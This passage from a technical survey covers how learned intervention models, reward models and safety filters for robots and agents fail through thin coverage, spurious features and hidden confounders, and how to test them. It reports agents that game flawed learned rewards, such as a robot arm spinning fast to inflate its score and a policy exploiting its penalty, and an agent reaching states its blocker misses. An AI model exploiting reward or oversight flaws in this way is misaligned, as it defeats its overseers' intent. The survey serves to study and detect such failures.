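Newer systems apply the same idea to robots, often with inputs closer to the agent's own. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that steps in when a robot arm stops making progress during training. It receives the same two camera views as the robot's policy, along with the instruction, the proposed action and recent estimates of how well the task is going. The average success rate was 88% with this system and 81% with a method that relied on human corrections alone. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%.

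However, Deng and colleagues used rules, not people, to label when to step in. The rules look for a decline, a plateau or a sudden drop in the estimated value of the robot's situation. The system's F1 of 0.882 therefore measures agreement with those rules, not how predictable human takeovers are.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor system, whose software learns during the robot's training when to step in. The software can leave the policy in control, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a program of scripted movements. It receives image features from a frozen copy of the policy's visual encoder, along with summaries of recent control choices, motion and force. It learns from task rewards and small penalties for giving help, again without imitating human takeovers.

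The successor also leaves the policy unassisted at regular intervals, which provides some evidence of what happens without an intervention. Its average success rate was 89.7%, compared with 83.7% for the original system in the same study, and people controlled 0.77% of training steps, down from 18.8%. Automated help still accounted for about 55% of steps.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the original system needed more human help because its recovery behaviour was fixed in advance and did not cover every failure the changing policy ran into. If so, this resembles what happened in Road Runner, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove this explanation.

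Neither study tested its system on new tasks or in changed scenes. Each used a single robot arm for five tasks, such as inserting a tube, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. Deng and colleagues varied the positions of the objects within those tasks. Lin and colleagues evaluated the robot's policy at several points in training. On a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's success rate rose from zero to 88% while its share of control rose from 36% to 91%. These figures measure how the policy improved, but not how good the decisions to intervene were at each stage.

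A third system is closer to the Atari experiment because it learns from real takeovers. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether an operator would be in control of a robot hand at the next step. The model's input is the agent's encoded observations and current action, so high accuracy would be evidence that this information is enough to predict human control. But they report no held-out accuracy, and the model could do well just by detecting takeovers already under way. One operator supplied all the labels, and Yin and colleagues warn that the model inherits that person's habits. They also tested only within the original workspace.

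### Scoring the model at later stages of training

A random held-out sample comes from the same period as the training data, so it cannot show how a model will perform once the agent has changed. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a change on models that predict robot failures rather than interventions, using 434 recorded runs of four robot policies. The average AUROC of a frozen model was 0.62 on its original task and 0.536, close to chance, after a switch to a new task and new policy weights. Because both changed together, the result does not show which caused the drop. For one policy, the score barely changed.

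Jadhav and colleagues also tried updating the model's last layer after each run. In the first ten runs after a switch, the updated and frozen models both scored 0.53. By runs 21 to 30, the updated model scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. Both models used the same camera-based features, so the features still contained information about failure that the frozen model was not using.

Developers can run a similar check on a learned intervention model:

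1. Save the agent and its logs at several points in training.
2. At each point, ask the overseer to label a sample of moments, including some that the model let through.
3. Score the original model on each sample and on a random held-out sample from the early data. Report precision, recall and the base rate for each.
4. If the score drops, retrain the model on part of the new sample with the same inputs, and test it on the rest.

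If retraining restores the score, label errors or thin coverage probably caused the drop. If it doesn't, the tester still has to rule out a weak predictor and missing history, as with the robot arms.

Samples taken later in training may contain very few dangerous moments. In Pong, catastrophic proposals fell from one in 166 observations to about one in 100,000 as the agent improved. A random sample of 10,000 observations would contain about 60 early in training and probably none later. The tester can add moments just before actual accidents, decisions close to the blocking threshold, and games played by an agent trained to seek out catastrophes. The tester can then see which dangers the model misses, but not how often they arise in ordinary play.

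One round of checks is not enough either. In Road Runner, a check after 10 million frames could have missed the problem because the agent had not yet found the corner. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that when an agent meets some situations only late in training, a person must either watch throughout or be called back when something new appears. The second option needs software that recognises new situations, and in Road Runner it would have had to do so before the agent reached the corner and started dying there.

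## A feeding robot: learned rewards that rest on the wrong features

The Atari Blocker failed when an agent found a position that the Blocker's training images barely covered. Learned reward models are even more exposed to this problem, because the agent trains to raise the model's score and will exploit whatever the model gets wrong. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied such errors in simulated robots, including an arm that feeds a person with a spoon. The data were preferences between pairs of runs, not interventions, and a program generated them by comparing the runs using the task's true reward. The researchers could therefore check a learned reward against the true one, which developers who rely on human judgments usually can't do.

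### Accurate on test pairs, poor at feeding

The researchers first trained an expert policy on the true reward, then produced worse runs by replacing some or all of its actions with random ones. They compared 324 runs with one another, which gave 52,326 pairs. They trained a neural network on these pairs as the reward model, then trained a new policy using only that model's score.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
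|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The new policies failed because they were trained toward the wrong goal, not because they were undertrained. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward averaged only 124. Under the true reward, their scores were −27 and 129, respectively.

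The main error in feeding concerned the spoon's position. Let d be the spoon's distance from the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward falls as the absolute distance |d| grows, so 10 cm behind the mouth is as bad as 10 cm in front. The learned reward fell as d grew, so it gave a higher reward to a spoon behind the head than to one in the mouth. The two rewards agree in front of the face, and most training runs approached from there. The network received the position it needed, but its data rarely showed why the sign mattered, which makes this another case of thin coverage.

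Success in this task rose with more data, from 6% with 780 pairs to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. But accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide for choosing a reward model. In experiments that added errors to the preferences, models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

### Hiding the food from the reward model

In a second experiment, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's input. The success rate was 97% when the reward model received everything relevant to the preferences and 4% when the food information was missing. In the latter case, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

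A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view. It didn't need to observe the food, because the reward changed when food was spilled or eaten. An agent can therefore have enough information to behave well but too little to predict how a person would judge its behaviour. If interventions can't be predicted from an agent's input, the agent may only need a better training signal to act safely, rather than another sensor.

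Full information produced 97% success here but 60% in the first experiment, probably because the network here was larger. The first experiment used two layers of 128 and 64 units. The 97% model appears to have used three layers of 256, since a measurement reported for it matches one reported for a network of that size. If so, the smaller network accounted for much of the failure in the first experiment, although it received the same information.

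### Four probes of a learned reward

The simplest test is to remove suspect features and retrain. In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the model also received joint angles and speeds. Success improved steadily as the researchers removed these. In feeding, removing irrelevant features didn't help, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the true reward also uses. The itch-scratching robot kept failing even when the researchers removed irrelevant features, added data and used larger networks. It improved greatly only when they added an input for whether a scratch had occurred, which the model could in principle have worked out from its other inputs.

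Permanently discarding an input may also remove information that other tasks need, according to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The paper describes an earlier system that ignores the wrist camera only while the gripper is closed.

In a second probe, the tester runs the new policy and calculates how much the learned reward would change at each step if each input increased slightly. For the spoon's position, this slope should change sign as the spoon passes the mouth, but it stayed almost constant. An input with a small slope can still have a large effect if it varies widely. In the reaching task, the slope for the arm's speed was only slightly positive, but the policy raised the learned reward by spinning the arm very fast. The tester should therefore also report how widely each input varies.

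A tester can also compare the learned and true rewards directly. Tien and colleagues used a measure called EPIC, which is designed to ignore differences that don't affect which policy is best. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, and its value depends on the states where the tester compares them.

| Feeding reward model | Distance from true reward on training states | Distance on states the new policy reaches |
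|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct preferences | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Trained on preferences with random errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Trained without information about the food | 0.684 | 0.699 |

On the training states, the model with faulty labels looks better than the one with correct labels, but it looks worse on the states that the new policies reach. Hiding the food, by contrast, produces a large distance even on the training states. This difference would help tell missing information from other errors, but the evidence comes from one task, and a spurious feature that stood in for the food during training could hide the difference.

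The last probe measures how far the new policy has moved from the training data. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish states and actions in 50 training runs from those in 50 runs of the new policy. They used its outputs to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions and added the results. The total is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and grows as they become easier to tell apart. It was 4.7 for the model with full information and 45.7 for the one without the food.

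A large shift isn't necessarily bad, because many training runs contained random actions and a competent policy ought to look different from them. In feeding, removing the irrelevant features raised the measure from 4.7 to 7.0, although those features weren't the main problem. The measure is most useful for deciding which runs a person should inspect.

### Replacing the true reward with human labels

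These probes need different kinds of outside knowledge.

| Probe | Use of the true reward | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove features and retrain | Identifies suspect features and scores the new policy | Knowledge of the task, and people who judge the new runs |
| Map which inputs move the score | None | Someone who knows how each input should affect the score |
| Compare learned and true rewards | Essential | Fresh human comparisons of old and new runs |
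| Measure the shift in states | None | Nothing needed |

The tester can make new comparisons by pairing runs of the new policy with successful demonstrations, then ask people which they prefer and check whether the learned reward agrees. A small sample may be enough, because a model that is wrong on 2.4% of ordinary pairs would be wrong on five or more of 20 less than once in 10,000 tries. People are less consistent than a program, so they should also relabel some of the old pairs to show how much disagreement is normal. They also need to know what matters and be able to see it, since someone who watches a video with the food out of frame will make the same mistake as the reward model.

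Fresh labels can expose an error without correcting it. Tien and colleagues added ten runs of the latest policy to the data, labelled the new pairs, and updated both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds of this, the model still had a low test error and the policy still performed poorly. Penalising the policy for moving away from the training data also failed, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty. In Road Runner, by contrast, corrected labels and one round of retraining removed most of the deaths.

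### The brake light

An imitation learner may copy an expert's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from recordings. One receives only the view through the windscreen, while the other also receives the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so when the light is on in one frame, the driver is usually braking in the next. The second network therefore learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian.

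Extra information therefore improves the driver's predictions but worsens its driving. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment with the same pattern. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than one without them, but it had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3), although these figures varied widely.

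Their remedy is to train a policy for every possible set of features and then find out which one works:

1. Give each of the n features a switch, which creates 2ⁿ possible sets.
2. Train a single network on the expert's data, setting the switches at random each time and telling the network which ones are off.
3. Try some settings in the environment and record the total reward for each run.
4. Use linear regression to estimate how much each feature helps, and favour promising settings in later trials.
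5. Keep the setting with the best estimate.

The Pong experiment used 30 features, which can be combined into about a billion sets. The search estimates one weight per feature instead of testing every set, so it recovered the performance lost to the misleading input within relatively few runs. On two simpler control tasks, it found the correct features after tens of runs.

The alternative is to find the states where the candidate policies disagree most, ask an expert what she would do there, and keep the setting that best matches her answers. In the warehouse, these states would include ones where the lamp is lit but there is no forklift. This worked with few questions on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert isn't the same as earning a high reward. The trial runs don't require an expert, but they require a score for each run, such as the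 number of collisions.

Both versions work best when each feature has its own input. Results got worse when the researchers mixed the inputs of one control task. Choosing features also wouldn't have fixed the feeding robot, which needed the spoon's position but used it wrongly.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the brake light as a case of hidden confounding, in which a road hazard both makes the expert brake and turns on the light. The remedy depends on whether the hazard is really hidden. If the windscreen view shows a pedestrian, the network can ignore the light and predict braking from the pedestrian. If the expert was reacting to a siren that the network can't hear, removing the light leaves the network with nothing to predict the braking from.

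### When the hidden variable itself shifts

Adding the missing sensor later may not make the old data usable. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) considers an expert whose decisions depended on a context missing from the records, such as a patient's disability. The new agent observes the context, but how often each context occurs may have changed since the expert's data was recorded, and the original frequencies are unknown.

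Suppose the warehouse company fits its robot with a microphone. The old log contains only clear images and the 10.8% stop rate of a supervisor who stopped the robot for most forklifts and rarely otherwise. A supervisor who did the opposite, in a building where forklifts come on 90% of runs, would have the same stop rate, 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.108. The robot therefore can't learn from these records alone whether the sound of a forklift is a reason to stop or to go.

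If the company knew that forklifts had come on 10% of runs, it could rule out the second supervisor, who would have stopped the robot on 81.2% of all runs. Knowing the forklift rate would not help if it were exactly 50%, because both supervisors would then have stopped the robot equally often.

The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that there are at least as many contexts as actions, that the context doesn't affect how the recorded state changes, and that the learner has access to neither the reward nor the old mix of contexts. Under these assumptions, two expert policies can leave identical records even though, for some reward, one is the best possible policy and the other the worst. No method of imitation can therefore be safe in all these cases without further information, though the theorem doesn't show that every such dataset is useless.

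Recorded collisions would provide that information. The second supervisor would have allowed about 4,410 collisions in 10,000 runs, compared with 59 for the first. Collisions break the theorem's second assumption, because what happens after the robot moves now depends on whether a forklift is there.

More encouragingly, Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that any policy that reproduces the expert's overall pattern of states and actions is optimal if the reward doesn't depend on the hidden context and the expert's data includes every context the agent will meet. They tested this with an agent that had to reach a goal in a maze. The expert's records omitted the layout of the walls, which affected how the agent could move but not what it was trying to reach. The agent did about as well when the mix of layouts changed as when it stayed the same.

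The other extreme occurred in a simulated recommendation system. Imitation worked well when users' hidden characteristics had the same distribution as in the expert's data, and got worse as the distribution moved away. At the largest shift, the imitator's policy was nearly optimal by its own measure of success, but its true performance was catastrophic. When the agent also received the true reward, it could still use the expert's data to learn faster.

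### Breaking the correlation on purpose

If two features always occur together in the data, a tester can create cases where they don't. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks for this purpose. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Training runs often end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model may learn to favour calm water. An agent can then earn a high score by stopping anywhere.

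They also proposed a way of choosing which runs people should compare. It picks the run whose rank would reveal most about the reward model's uncertain weights, then places it in a complete ranking of the runs collected so far. In a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, the average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. The method had the highest average on five of the six tasks, but they call the statistical evidence not particularly strong because there were only five repetitions per task.

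The repetitions differed mainly in how often the reward model learned the wrong goal. A developer could use this variation as a low-effort warning by training several reward models and checking whether they rank new runs differently. Agreement would be less informative because the models may all have learned the same wrong feature.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models to prefer runs in which a simulated robot handled the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. The researchers then tested the models with the colours swapped. In the picking task, accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.54 for a standard model that received the simulator's state variables, and from 0.83 to 0.17 for one that received images. The image-based model's score was far below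 chance, which suggests that it mostly chose by colour. In the pushing task, however, the standard state-based model still scored 0.99 after the swap.

Adding a reason ("the cube is larger") to each preference raised the state-based model's accuracy after the swap to 0.82, or to 0.78 when only a quarter of the preferences had reasons. With images, training with reasons reached 0.71 on two tasks and 0.96 on four. Some of that improvement came from the variety of tasks, since the larger cube was red in some and blue in others. Even without reasons, training on all four raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.53.

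A program generated these reasons, and they were always correct. An overseer's explanations would be less reliable, but even a short note with each intervention could help, as the college advisers' comments did. If an overseer wrote "I heard a forklift," a developer would know that she wasn't reacting to the lamp.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same kind of test to a language agent that can search the web or run code. During training, factual questions came with a formatting cue and usually required a search, while maths questions required code. When the researchers added the cue to a maths question, the agent searched the web instead of running code.

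Sometimes the existing data contain exceptions. *UNMASK* (2026) tests text classifiers on examples where a cue is present but the correct label isn't the one associated with it. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often than it does without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. This test requires correct labels but no new examples. It wouldn't work in the first warehouse building, where the lamp is on only when a forklift is coming, so someone would have to switch the lamp on when no forklift is coming.

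*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) defines the ideal robot policy as one whose action is independent of the suspect feature, given the true cause. A tester can check this by changing the background without moving the object. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained policies to predict the features of future scenes that stay the same when the appearance changes. Their method reduced reliance on visual shortcuts and achieved 69.1% success on a robustness benchmark, 11.4 points above the best alternative.

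Some reward models explain their choices, and these explanations are another kind of evidence. *R-Align* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to check whether the explanations supported the correct judgments. Depending on the benchmark, the rate of right answers with unsound reasons was 37–62% for one reward model and 20–40% for another. Such checks can identify models that deserve closer testing, although a written explanation may not describe what determined the choice.

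### Learned safety costs

A cost model can also react to a word instead of the danger that word usually signals. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) examined an existing cost model that scores how harmful a chatbot's replies are. In one case, a user asked how a character in a novel might pick a lock, and the chatbot advised calling a locksmith or waiting. The model rated this reply unsafe, with a score of 0.80. It gave 0.70 to a refusal that called an attack "dangerous and unethical". Experts considered both replies safe.

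The researchers blame sensitivity to keywords, but selected examples can't show how common the problem is. A stronger test would replace the suspect word without changing the meaning. The researchers say training may also be a cause, because five replies produce ten pairwise comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels. Training the model to rank one safe reply below another can therefore move the lower-ranked reply's score into the unsafe range.

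For physical agents, a tester can map the learned cost over positions. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) does this for simulated highway driving. When the training labels marked only the final unsafe moment, the learned cost was near zero elsewhere, even when the car was dangerously close to other vehicles. This resembles the problem with penalising only the last step before a takeover. Spreading the cost over earlier steps made the learned cost rise gradually as the car approached traffic.

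Other failures happen because the robot lacks information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm trained to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. The arm succeeded in all 20 trials with an ordinary camera and an infrared one, but failed in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

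Accuracy understated how much worse the ordinary camera was than infrared. A classifier using the ordinary camera's images was right about overheating 87% of the time, compared with 97% for infrared. But the images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while infrared removed 80%. The uncertainty calculation is the same as in the added-inputs test for cars, with a safety outcome in place of the takeover. The evaluation used a tenth of just 40 recorded lifts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

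In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. Camera images removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice had already spilled, but they didn't show whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. With a touch sensor, this happened only once. A safety model therefore needs to be tested against labels for what will happen next as well as labels for what is happening now.

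Even when an observation contains the relevant fact, the agent may discard it while compressing the image into a smaller set of internal features. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure of this loss that requires only logged actions and labels for whether each turned out safe. They group similar internal features and actions into cells, then calculate the overlap, the share of safe cases that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe case. To block every unsafe action in the log, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe ones.

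A tester can find out where the information was lost by training a second encoder on the same observations using the safety labels. If its overlap is much lower than the original's, the original encoder discarded useful information. If both overlaps are high, the observations may lack the information, or the second encoder may also be poor. In a visual navigation task, a separate safety encoder had the lowest overlap of three designs, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions.

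The measure suits settings where the same action in the same state always has the same result. In the warehouse, a few runs end in a collision even without a forklift. A single such collision makes its whole cell count towards the overlap, so with enough data the overlap would be 100% whether or not the lamp was in view. Collision rates would distinguish the two cases, because in the first building they are far higher with the lamp on than off.
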